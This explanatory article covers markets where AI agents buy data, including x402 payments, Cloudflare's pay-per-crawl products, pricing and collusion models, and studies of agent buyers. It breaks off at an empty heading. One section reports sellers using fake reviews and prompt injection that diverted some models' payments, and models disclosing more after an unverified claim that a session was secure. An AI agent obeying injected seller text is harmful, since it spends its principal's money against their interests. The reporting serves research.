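# Markets in which AI agents buy and sell data: collusion, separate niches and arms races

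## What do AI agents buy and sell, and how do they pay for it?

An AI agent is a program, today usually one that runs on a language model, that takes actions such as searching, pricing and paying on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Since 2025, several payment systems have allowed agents to buy web pages, data feeds, software tools and the output of other models, often for a few cents at a time and with no person approving each purchase. When agents buy data, they usually get data access, the right to read or query the data. The seller keeps the data and can immediately sell the same access again. Researchers have modelled software agents that trade information since the 1990s. These models and later experiments suggest that sellers may keep prices high together or settle into separate niches, or that rivals may spend ever more money to keep up with each other. The outcome depends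 on the characteristics of the goods, who sets the price and who can see it.

### One purchase, step by step

Mohanadasan (2026), in *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, described a test in which his own website charged AI agents one cent to read a research article. The site uses x402, an open payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. The protocol takes its name from HTTP status 402, "Payment Required", a reply code that has been part of the web's technical standard since 1997 and that almost nobody used before. The test site, *Pay per crawl, live*, sets out the exchange in five steps:

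1. The agent sends an ordinary request for the page.
2. The server holds the page back and returns status 402, with a header that states the price, the currency, the payment network and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, a program that holds its funds and its signing key, signs an authorisation for that amount. The agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that stands between buyer and seller, checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
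5. The server returns the article and a receipt.

The agent pays in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token that its issuer, here the company Circle, ties to the dollar). The facilitator also pays the network's fee for recording the transfer (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*), so the agent needs only USDC in its wallet.

Mohanadasan recorded five payments on 15 September 2026, one of them by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He ran the agents that made them, and they paid with worthless test tokens because the site settles payments on a practice copy of the Base blockchain. The test is good evidence that the payment mechanism works, but it provides no evidence that other people's agents would pay real money for the article.

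Three details of the exchange can affect competition. First, the agent sees the price before the content, so it has to decide whether to buy data it hasn't read, a difficulty known as the inspection paradox. Second, the seller quotes the price to any program that requests it, even one that never pays, so a rival seller can check the price every few seconds for almost no money and match or undercut it just as fast. Third, the buyer needs no account. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper describe the payment itself as the buyer's credential in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*. A seller may then know only a customer's wallet address, which makes it hard to reward a loyal customer or find out which one passed the data on.

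### Who sells, and what is already live

Akamai, a company that delivers web content for other firms, distinguishes bots that copy publishers' pages from agents that call paid data feeds and services while carrying out a task. Publishers worry mostly about the bots, and the main product for charging them is pay per crawl, which Cloudflare launched on 1 July 2025. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk, for instance to train a model. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, so it can stop a crawler before its request reaches the publisher.

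Search Engine Journal's *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* describes a Cloudflare system in which a publisher sets one flat price per request for its whole domain. A crawler that agrees to pay gets the page, any other crawler gets a 402 reply with the price, and Cloudflare processes the payment. A year after launch, the product was still in private beta, open only to selected users. Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) reports a design in which the content owner sets a minimum price and the crawler a maximum bid. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added a similar charging feature to its firewall on 15 June 2026. Sites can vary its prices by section and type of bot. A smaller firm, TollBit, runs a marketplace for the same purpose. The drawback for publishers is that a crawler that declines to pay will not cite or recommend the page.

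Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway is meant for data services, tool makers and model providers as well as publishers. Cloudflare announced it on 1 July 2026 with a waiting list and opened a closed beta on 30 September. Sellers based in the United States can apply (Cloudflare, *Monetization Gateway beta*, 2026), but the broader public cannot use it yet (Grigera Naón, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, 2026). A seller writes a rule that specifies the web address, the price and whether everyone or only verified bots must pay. The price can be the same for every request or depend on the work involved. If it depends on the work, the agent authorises a maximum and the seller's server reports the actual amount afterwards.

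Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* lists four live uses. Two of them sell information. Ceramic.ai sells web searches at a fixed price each, and Stocktwits, a social network for investors, sells market signals. API2PDF sells a tool that turns documents into PDF files, and charges for the computing and bandwidth each conversion uses. Cloudflare itself sells answers from four openly available language models.

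Ceramic.ai also buys information. Under a separate Cloudflare programme, Pay Per Use, it pays content sites when their material appears in its search results. It selects from this information and sells the selection, which is the role of a broker in the models of information markets.

In Pay Per Use, also in beta, the AI company instead names the use it will pay for and the price, and publishers accept or refuse. Cloudflare checks that each reported use belongs to an enrolled publisher, but relies on the AI company to report how often it used each page. If a few large buyers set prices this way, they could collude to keep them low, just as sellers could collude to keep prices high when they set them.

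Less is ready on the buying side. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, published in the summer of 2026, Papper promised accounts for agents with an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum size per transaction. The principal would set these limits once, and the agent would shop within them. At the time, customers could only claim a name for a future wallet, and in September Mohanadasan noted that these names could not yet hold funds. But FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that AWS has let agents on its platform pay through wallets from Coinbase or the payment company Stripe since May 2026.

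### How large the market is

In October 2026, Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchain records, published its *Geography of Crypto Report 2026*. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, the report found more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the most used network, since May 2025. Over 87% of them were for between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The figure runs to September 2026 and counts only payments, not users or dollars, as the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* points out.

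The payments add up to little money. Hodge, who writes for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, traced about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on the Base, Solana and Polygon networks since May 2025. FintecDaily gives 165 million payments and over $50 million for x402 as a whole. But Godberry Studios attribute the same two totals to a Coinbase statement of late April 2026, so these figures are probably half a year older than the Chainalysis report. After adjusting the raw records, Visa counts only $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments. Coinbase's claim of "hundreds of millions in volume" fits these records only if "volume" means the number of payments, and even then only loosely.

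Hodge's totals work out at an average of 26 cents a payment, while Chainalysis finds that most payments are below ten cents. The average is higher because of a small number of large payments. According to FintecDaily, payments above one dollar made up 95% of the value by early 2026, so the customers who make most of the payments are largely not the ones who spend most of the money.

Nor is all of it trade. Hodge removed wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. About half of the value disappeared, which left $25.62 million. Much of what remained need not involve agents at all, because a scheduled script or a load test leaves the same record on the ledger as an agent making a choice. Hodge therefore set an upper and a lower bound:

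- The permissive test accepts any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount.
- The strict test demands in addition that the pattern last for months, and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller.

Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value passes, or between $150,000 and $1.9 million since the protocol began. Hodge also estimates that agents currently spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is near the bottom of the range.

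These tests can miss real agents. An agent that buys the same feed at the same price every hour looks exactly like a script, and Hodge concedes that many agents today may behave this way. The omission matters less for studying competition, because an agent that never considers a second seller puts no pressure on the first one's price. This evidence suggests that the market in which agents compare sellers and choose between them is very small.

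Traffic on x402 has also been unstable. Much of the early traffic came from PING, a joke cryptocurrency that people could create only by paying through x402. In the first half of 2026, most of the value that Hodge could assign to a seller went to a single payment contract, and AI services returned in the middle of the year through one payment router. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* put the number of payments on Base above 100 million after roughly three quarters and reported that growth was slowing in early 2026.

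The figures on returning customers are more encouraging. Of the wallets that first received money in the second quarter of 2026, 89.3% received more within 30 days, compared with 70.6% of those that first received money in the third quarter of 2025. However, Chainalysis included only wallets that had paid on at least two separate days, so both percentages exclude people who tried the system once and left. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) concludes that the numbers do not yet establish a consolidated market, which seems right.

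According to FintecDaily, AI agents spend the most on model inference, the running of a model to produce an answer, which is closer to computing power than to data. Data and search services come next, and then automated checks of program code and financial information. There are no sales figures for data sold through Cloudflare's new products. Search Engine Journal notes that the company's beta announcements include neither transaction counts nor payouts.

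### What makes data an unusual good

Data can be expensive to collect, but a seller who has paid for reporters or sensors can copy the data for each additional buyer for a tiny fraction of a cent. Handling the payment may well cost more than making the copy. According to Godberry Studios, Coinbase's own facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month, which are free. Beyond that allowance, a seller loses money on any sale priced below a tenth of a cent.

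Data is also non-rival, which means that one buyer can use it without leaving less for others. Computing power is different, because a processor that is busy with one agent's job cannot take another's. Scarcity alone can therefore raise the price of processors, but not the price of a data feed. If a data feed stays expensive, the reason must be the cost of gathering the data, a lack of competing sellers or restraint among sellers. The value of data to a buyer can still depend on who else has it. A trading agent that alone knows tomorrow's harvest figures can profit from them, but its profit shrinks with every competitor that buys the same file.

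Much data goes stale, at very different speeds. A signal about the mood of the stock market may be worth paying for when it appears but worthless the next day, while an archive of court decisions keeps its value for years. Buyers come back for newer data, so the same sellers compete repeatedly for the same customers. A seller of fresh data also competes with older copies of its own product, which someone may offer for less or give away.

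A former customer can resell the content of a page it bought. The copy is as good as the original, and the reseller never paid to collect the data. Contracts and copyright restrict resale, and the terms of Pay Per Use specify what the AI company may do with the content. But a seller that knows its buyers only as wallet addresses will have trouble enforcing such terms. Resale works best against slow-moving sellers of long-lived data. If a feed loses its value within a minute, a reseller usually can't offer the data in time.

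Finally, two datasets may be substitutes or complements. Write *v*(A) for what dataset A alone is worth to a buyer, and *v*(A, B) for what both are worth together. The datasets are substitutes for that buyer if *v*(A, B) is less than *v*(A) + *v*(B), and complements if it is more. Two feeds of the same share prices are perfect substitutes, because the second adds nothing and *v*(A, B) equals *v*(A). A list of house sales and a map of flood zones are complements for an insurer, who needs both to know which of the houses are in flood zones. The same pair can be substitutes for one buyer and complements for another. Somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only one weather forecast, but a power company that averages several forecasts to reduce its errors may gain a lot from a second.

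A free substitute limits what sellers can charge. The x402 records may contain an example, though it involves inference rather than data. Among the inference payments that Chainalysis could assign to a country, wallets in the United States made 88.1% and wallets in China 0.1%. Eric Jardine, the firm's head of research, suggests in iProUP's report that Chinese developers run open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines and so need to buy less from outside. This is conjecture, and location data on wallets is patchy.

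### Two sellers of the same data

To tell whether a price is suspiciously high, we need to know what competing sellers would charge. Economic theory can predict that price. The simplest case has two sellers, A and B, who offer identical data.

Suppose that 1,000 agents a day each want one copy and will each pay up to 5 cents. Serving a copy costs the seller *c* = 0.1 cents, about the facilitator's fee. Both sellers post a price at the same moment. The agents compare the prices and take the lower one; if the prices are equal, half the agents go to each seller. A's profit for the day, in cents, is then:

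- (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*) × 1,000 if A is cheaper than B,
- (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*) × 500 if the prices are equal,
- 0 if A is dearer.

If both charge 5 cents, each sells 500 copies and earns 4.9 × 500 = 2,450 cents, or $24.50. If A then cuts its price to 4.9 cents, it sells all 1,000 copies and earns 4.8 × 1,000 = 4,800 cents, or $48, while B earns nothing. B would earn more by charging 4.8 cents than by staying at 5, and A would then earn more by going lower still. The same reasoning applies at every equal price above cost, because a tiny cut doubles the number of buyers and barely reduces the profit per copy.

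It stops applying at 0.1 cents. There, a seller who raises its price alone loses every customer, and a seller who lowers it alone loses money on every copy. A set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone is a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. The price in the Nash equilibrium of a single round is the competitive benchmark, and any price above the benchmark is supracompetitive. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this undercutting in 1883, with mineral water in place of data. (If prices can move only in whole steps, the sellers may also come to rest a step or two above cost, which changes little.)

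The argument assumes that the data are identical, that buyers see all prices and choose the cheapest, that either seller could serve every buyer, and that sellers consider only the current round. Data sellers can serve every buyer almost by definition. Agents may come closer than people to comparing all prices, since Papper expects them to try dozens or hundreds of services to find the best one for a task. The payment records offer little evidence that real agents shop so carefully.

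At the benchmark price of 0.1 cents a copy, neither seller recovers any of the cost of gathering the data. If gathering costs each of them $20 a day, each loses $20 a day, and a newcomer who can foresee this will not collect data that another seller already offers. So a market with two competing sellers of identical data tends not to last. One seller may give up, one may change its product until the two no longer compete for the same buyers, or both may find a way to stop undercutting each other.

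Once the two products differ, the benchmark price rises above the cost of a copy. For example, if buyers switch only gradually when a price changes, A might sell 10 − *p*<sub>A</sub> + ½*p*<sub>B</sub> hundred copies a day, with prices in cents, and B's sales would follow the same rule with A and B swapped. The plus sign means that the products are substitutes, so when B raises its price, some of its buyers switch to A. If copying is free, A's profit is *p*<sub>A</sub>(10 − *p*<sub>A</sub> + ½*p*<sub>B</sub>), which is largest when *p*<sub>A</sub> = ½(10 + ½*p*<sub>B</sub>). If both sellers set their prices this way, without colluding, both charge the benchmark price of 6.67 cents and each earns about $44 a day.

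The two sellers could earn more if both charged 10 cents. Each would then make $50 a day, and their combined profit would be as high as possible. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because a seller who cuts to 7.5 cents while the other stays at 10 earns $56.25. The price would stay at 10 cents only if something kept the sellers from undercutting each other.

If the products are complements instead, the sign changes and A sells 10 − *p*<sub>A</sub> − ½*p*<sub>B</sub> hundred copies. The benchmark falls to 4 cents, and the price that maximises joint profit is even lower, at 3.33 cents. A seller of flood maps who raises the price also drives away customers for the house-sales data, and sellers who set prices separately ignore each other's losses. If they coordinate, both they and their buyers gain. Joint pricing can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on whether the sellers' data are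 substitutes or complements, and a high price is evidence of collusion only against a benchmark that takes this into account. Researchers can calculate the benchmark exactly in a simulation, because they choose the demand, but anyone studying a real market has to estimate it from sales.

### What collusion, niches and an arms race would look like

Repeated undercutting like A and B's is called a price war. It may end with prices at cost, or prices may jump back up and the cutting start again. Sellers can escape a price war by colluding or by moving into separate niches. In an arms race, they compete through spending instead of price.

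Collusion here means that sellers together keep prices above the competitive benchmark. It is explicit if they arrange this by communicating, and tacit if they have no agreement, exchange no messages, and each holds its price only because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. A price that stays above the benchmark is a sign of collusion but doesn't prove it. For example, A and B from the identical case might both ask 5 cents week after week because they are colluding, or because buyers never compare prices. Distinguishing the two requires observing what happens after a seller cuts its price.

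Niche separation is a pattern in which each seller serves different topics or buyers and rivals stay out, whatever the reason. The sellers' offers then have a low overlap, which can be measured by dividing the number of topics both cover by the number at least one covers. If A and B each follow 40 companies and have 4 in common, they cover 76 between them and the overlap is 4/76, about 5%. This split can arise innocently, because one seller knows shipping and the other knows banks. The same 5% overlap can also result from an agreement or the fear of retaliation, in which case the split is market division, a form of collusion.

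An arms race is escalating spending by rivals whose gains depend on being ahead of each other, so that much of the spending cancels out. For example, two trading agents compete for $10 of daily profit, before data costs, which goes to whichever has the fresher data or is split equally if they are level. If both buy an hourly feed for $1 a day, each clears $4. If one switches to a minute-by-minute feed for $2, it clears $8 and the other loses $1. Once the other switches too, each clears $3. If both then upgrade again to a $3 feed, each clears $2. Their combined spending has risen from $2 to $6, and neither is ahead. Rising spending alone doesn't prove there is an arms race, because fresher data can also help both agents serve their principals better in absolute terms, for instance by avoiding mistakes.

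The $6 goes to whoever sells the feeds, which gives that seller a strong reason to bring out a faster one. The outcomes can also occur together. For example, two data sellers could divide up the companies they cover, each charge high prices for data on its own companies, and sell to trading agents that are racing each other for the newest figures.

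## Can an AI agent tell what data is worth before it pays?

The inspection paradox is hard to avoid: an agent needs to see data to judge what it is worth, but once it has seen the data, it has no reason to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in a 1962 essay on invention.

The paradox can drive good sellers out of a market, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain in *Conditional Recall*. Buyers who can't tell good information from bad will pay only what the average is worth, so the sellers of the best information leave. The average then falls, and buyers pay even less. George Akerlof described the same decline in 1970 for used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon".

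For example, suppose ten sellers offer datasets worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 cents, and collecting the data costs each seller 80% of its value per copy sold. A buyer who can't tell the datasets apart will pay at most the average value, 5.5 cents, which doesn't cover the costs of the sellers with the four best datasets. Once they leave, the average is 3.5 cents, and the next two sellers can't cover their costs either. After three more rounds, only the one-cent dataset remains.

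Real data sellers may leave the market more slowly. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so a seller with a good dataset can keep selling it for less than it cost to collect, and may only give up when the next edition is due. The paradox also matters less for cheap data from sellers that an agent visits often, because a useless page might cost the agent only a cent, and it can avoid that site in future. It matters most for expensive data that a buyer needs once.

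### Reading first and forgetting afterwards

A person who has read a report can't unread it, but a program can erase what it has read. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace on this difference, the Information Bazaar. A purchase works as follows:

1. A principal gives its agent a question and a budget.
2. The agent posts the question on a public board, with the most it is willing to spend.
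3. Sellers' agents search their documents and send offers. Each offer contains the full text of a passage and its price.
4. The buyer's agent reads the best offers, pays for the passages it wants and erases the others.
5. It may ask follow-up questions about what it has bought. It then writes its answer from the purchased passages alone.

The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. A model wrote the 110 questions from passages in the collection, so at least one passage on sale should answer each question. The experimenters called this the gold passage. They set prices by a rule based on the first author's citations. Sellers could not change these prices, so the simulation provides evidence about buyers but not about competition between sellers. It used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old.

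In one test, the agent saw two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, so buying both would waste money. GPT-4 and Llama 2 avoided buying both, but GPT-3.5 did so reliably only after "debate prompting", in which the model writes out an argument between a character who wants the best information and one who guards the budget. When one of the two copies cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more errors. The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Llama 2 favoured the last of three passages, GPT-3.5 tended to pass over the first, and GPT-4 had a slight bias against the last.

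To measure how price affects demand, Rahaman and colleagues varied the price of the gold passage from zero to $80 in the market's play money, while offering two other passages at $10 each. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose the alternatives more often as the gold passage's price rose. Llama 2 was less likely to buy the gold passage when it was very cheap, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality. A seller could lose sales to such buyers by cutting its price.

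Agents bought the gold passage alone more often when they could read passages before paying than when they saw only the titles of the paper and section. The increase was about 17% for GPT-4 and 18% for Llama 2, but only 5% for GPT-3.5. Llama 2's answers improved as its budget rose from $10 to $200, and for the same spending they were usually better when it could read before buying. Without inspection, the answers stopped improving once spending passed about $50. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 judgements it agreed with two human judges about as often as the two agreed with each other.

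The paper also offers a proof that inspection never makes a buyer worse off, but its experiments are better evidence. The proof assumes that reading a passage never makes it less attractive, which is odd because much of the benefit of inspection comes from finding out that a passage is bad.

Inspecting data also costs money. If a model costs $2 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads, a 5,000-token article costs one cent to read, as much as Mohanadasan charged for his. For purchases this small, it may be cheaper to buy without inspecting and remember which sellers' data was worth the price.

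### Why the seller must trust the session

In the Information Bazaar, the marketplace controls the buyers' agents and erases their memories. Sellers in a real market would need a reason to believe that the memories are erased.

Schlegel and Sun analyse what changes if players can credibly forget information. Game theory usually assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. In this model, a player can erase chosen information, and the other players can see that it has done so. In one arrangement, the buyer leaves the payment with an intermediary and reads the information. It then either keeps the information and lets the payment go through, or forgets it and gets the money back. With suitable payoffs, trade becomes an equilibrium, because a buyer who declines to pay doesn't keep the information.

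Forgetting can benefit the seller too. Suppose one customer wants the same product on two days, and the seller knows only that it is worth between zero and $1 a day to that customer, with every value equally likely. A seller who remembers the customer charges 30 cents on the first day and, if the customer buys, 60 cents on the second. Customers who foresee this buy on the first day only if the product is worth at least 60 cents to them, and the seller earns an average of 45 cents over the two days. A seller who forgets the customer overnight charges 50 cents each day and earns an average of 50 cents over the two days. Data sellers may face this problem, since an agent that returns with the same wallet address reveals something about what it is willing to pay.

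The main proposal for assuring sellers that a buyer's agent will forget data it doesn't buy is to run the sale in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The environment can issue an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes such a sale. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, the seller's agent reveals the information, and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the program releases the payment and the information together. If either refuses, the program deletes the session. The budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay by mistake, and the seller's agent can refuse an offer that is too low.

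Researchers have broken into these environments, for instance by timing how a processor uses its memory. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret between machines run by different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. Suppose that each provider's breach has a probability *p* of detection, independently of the others. The colluders then escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and share the secret's value *v*. Otherwise each pays a penalty *C*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

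(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *v*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] × *C*.

With three providers, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $100,000, a secret is safe up to a value, *v*, of $2.1 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the limit falls to about $112,000. For data, *v* can be far higher than the price of one copy, because a thief could sell the data to every other customer.

Even secure hardware doesn't help if the seller's agent can't recognise it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models answer a buyer's questions about an invention. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told the session was not secure and 0.45 when they were told it was secure. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and a failed one cut it to 0.09.

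Every model disclosed less after a failed attestation, but responses to a successful one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score was 0.64, compared with 0.24 on the bare claim, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Bottazzi and Park used messages about secure hardware rather than the hardware itself, and a model might also hold back as a bargaining tactic. But the rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is worrying, because a dishonest buyer can easily claim that a session is secure.

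An agent's decision whether to buy can also reveal something about the data, even after the agent deletes what it read. Suppose an agent asks a news service for reports of fraud at a company, reads what is on offer and buys nothing. Its principal may reasonably conclude, without paying, that there was nothing serious to find.

### Buying advice about what to buy

An agent that reads a passage may still misjudge it because it lacks the context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an agent forecasts an event that it initially gives a 10% chance. A seller has a striking claim that raises the estimate to 40%, and a correction that then lowers it to 20%. By the paper's formula for the value of information, the claim alone seems worth about seven times as much to the agent as the claim with the correction. The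 seller therefore earns more by leaving the correction out, even though the agent has read everything it paid for.

Under their remedy, the Recursive Inspection Protocol, the agent asks the market whether it should buy the claim before doing so, and other sellers can offer the correction. A second agent inspects these offers and can ask for advice on them in turn, down to a fixed depth. The agents then make their decisions from the deepest level upwards, taking into account all the advice bought below each one.

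An agent can make a worse choice if it discards that advice after deciding what to buy. For example, an agent choosing a meal considers buying the fact that raw legumes are toxic and, while deciding, learns that boiling removes the toxin. If it buys the first fact but discards the second, it will settle for rice when boiled legumes would have been better.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other protocol of the same general kind gives the buyer a higher expected benefit, calculated before the offers are known. The proof assumes an ideally rational agent and takes the sellers' offers as given. They also built a working server but report no experiment with competing sellers. If the protocol works in practice, it would create a business in selling corrections to other sellers' claims.

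### How well agents choose between sellers

Buyers also have to decide which data to inspect and when to stop. *Paying to Know* (2026) calls this the central open problem for agents that buy product information. In principle, an agent should buy another piece of data only if the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the payment and effort. If a wrong choice would cost $5 and new data would cut the chance of one from 20% to 10%, the data is worth 50 cents. The next piece is worth only 10 cents if it would cut the chance from 10% to 8%. But the agent has to estimate these probabilities before it has seen the data.

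An AI agent also can't inspect everything on offer. In the simulated data market of *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025), buyers choose from the top 20 search results. The agents in the Information Bazaar considered at most 50 offers and made their final choice from three. So even when a buyer can read data before paying, whoever controls the search still influences which data it considers.

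The most detailed evidence on how agents choose comes from markets for other goods and services. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets for Mexican restaurant meals and contractors' services. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A language model agent acted for each customer and each business. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid.

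The experimenters measured a customer's benefit as *V* × *F* − *P*. *V* is the value of having the request met, which they set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order includes every item and feature the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price paid. Consumer welfare is the sum of these benefits over all completed purchases.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when the search returned the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary text search, although the stronger models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored other requirements.

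When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more as the list grew, but this didn't improve its purchases.

One reason may be that agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. In tests with three identical businesses, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it varied widely. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a factor of 4.5. Customers lost nothing by this in the test because the businesses were identical. They would do worse if a later offer were better, unless the marketplace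 held back all offers until a deadline.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake customer reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 was also robust, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the strongest injections. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. This is also a problem when an agent inspects data before buying it, because the seller can hide instructions in a much longer text.

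### Rankings and descriptions that exploit the same errors

A marketplace and its sellers can profit from the same weakness in a buyer without cooperating. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shopping platform with six sellers of different quality. The platform chose how much weight its ranking gave to quality and to sellers' bids for a better position. It could also award badges and place decoy products. Sellers chose their bids and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to an AI buyer. Both sides used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation.

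Affonso ran each condition 100 times for 20,000 rounds and measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The comparison is with a platform that ranks by quality and sellers that don't manipulate:

| Who learns to exploit the buyer | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

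If the two effects added up, the combined loss would be 17.4%. The actual loss is more than twice that because manipulative descriptions work best near the top of the list, and a platform that sells positions lets sellers of bad products buy those places. When the platform ranks by quality, high-quality sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, so the manipulation steers buyers towards better products. In a further test with fixed rankings, sellers' manipulation helped consumers even when bids made up two thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when bids alone decided it.

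Prices here follow a fixed formula, so the whole loss comes from buyers getting worse products. The name "vertical tacit collusion" is somewhat misleading, because nobody keeps prices high for fear of retaliation.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the simulated buyer, which is a formula rather than a language model. Affonso calibrated it to earlier experiments, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of a page 77% of the time. In the formula, a high position counts for roughly nine times as much as the differences in quality and price, and this bias alone causes a loss of 29.4%. With an unbiased buyer, the extra loss from combining the two strategies fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly between them.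 Agents like these could therefore lose much less than the simulation suggests, although three listings may be too few to reveal the bias.

### What buyers' mistakes do to prices

Neither study involved trading data, so their figures don't apply directly to data markets. But whatever the product, buyers' mistakes change which strategies are profitable. In the example of the two sellers of identical data, A and B can serve 1,000 agents a day at a cost of 0.1 cents a copy. When all the agents compared prices, A and B undercut each other until the price fell to 0.1 cents.

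Now suppose that 800 of the agents take the first offer they receive, as long as it is no more than 5 cents, and only the other 200 compare prices. Half of the 800 see A's offer first and half see B's. A can charge 5 cents, sell to its 400 and earn 4.9 × 400 = 1,960 cents, or $19.60, whatever B does. A can win the other 200 only by undercutting B, which would bring its sales to 600 copies. Below a price of about 3.4 cents, those 600 copies earn less than $19.60, so A would do better to go back to 5 cents, and so would B in the same position.

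So neither seller has a reason to charge less than about 3.4 cents, even though they aren't colluding. The competitive benchmark depends on how carefully buyers shop, and a researcher who assumes that all of them compare prices could mistake high prices caused by careless buyers for collusion.

If all 1,000 agents take the first offer, a price cut wins no customers. Both sellers charge 5 cents and earn $24.50 a day each, but a seller that always answered first would earn $49. It would profit from spending anything less than $24.50 a day on faster servers, while spending on better data would bring no extra sales. Letting agents inspect data before they pay will not keep good sellers in the market if the agents stop at the first acceptable offer.

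## When do sellers of information take separate niches, and when do they fight price wars?

Two sellers of identical data who face careful buyers undercut each other until neither earns back the cost of collecting the data. A seller can escape by covering a different topic, but it has little reason to stay there if its rival's topic is more profitable. *Dynamics of an information-filtering economy* (Kephart, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) is an early and detailed study of this choice, from an IBM research group that expected billions of software agents to trade information over the internet. It models a small market of this kind with mathematics and simulation. The agents follow simple rules, and no real customers took part.

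### A market for news articles

The section *Model of the news filtering economy* describes three kinds of agents:

- A source publishes one article at a time. It assigns the article to a category and offers it to every broker at a fixed price.
- Brokers buy articles and resell them. Each broker controls its own price and how likely it is to buy from each category.
- Consumers choose which brokers to subscribe to and which articles to pay for.

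A broker that buys an article immediately sends it to all its subscribers. They read it and pay only if they want to use it. A consumer who gets the same article from several brokers pays the cheapest one. Every article that interests a consumer is worth the same amount, *V*, and every other article is worth nothing. In the model, nobody uses an article without paying, so the inspection paradox doesn't arise.

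Two costs drive the results. The broker pays a sending cost for every copy it delivers, and the consumer pays a processing cost for every article it receives, interesting or not. Either side can refuse or cancel a subscription. If *P* is the price and *g* is the share of the broker's articles that interest the consumer, a subscription lasts only if:

- *g* × *P* is more than the sending cost, so that the broker gains, and
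- *g* × (*V* − *P*) is more than the processing cost, so that the consumer gains.

For example, suppose that an interesting article is worth 10 cents to the consumer, and that sending an article and processing it cost 1.5 cents each. At a price of 5 cents, the broker and the consumer both want the subscription if the consumer likes more than 30% of the articles. At a price of 2 cents, the consumer would subscribe if it liked just 19% of them, but the broker would have to turn away anyone who liked less than 75%, because it would lose money on them.

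### How many topics a single broker covers

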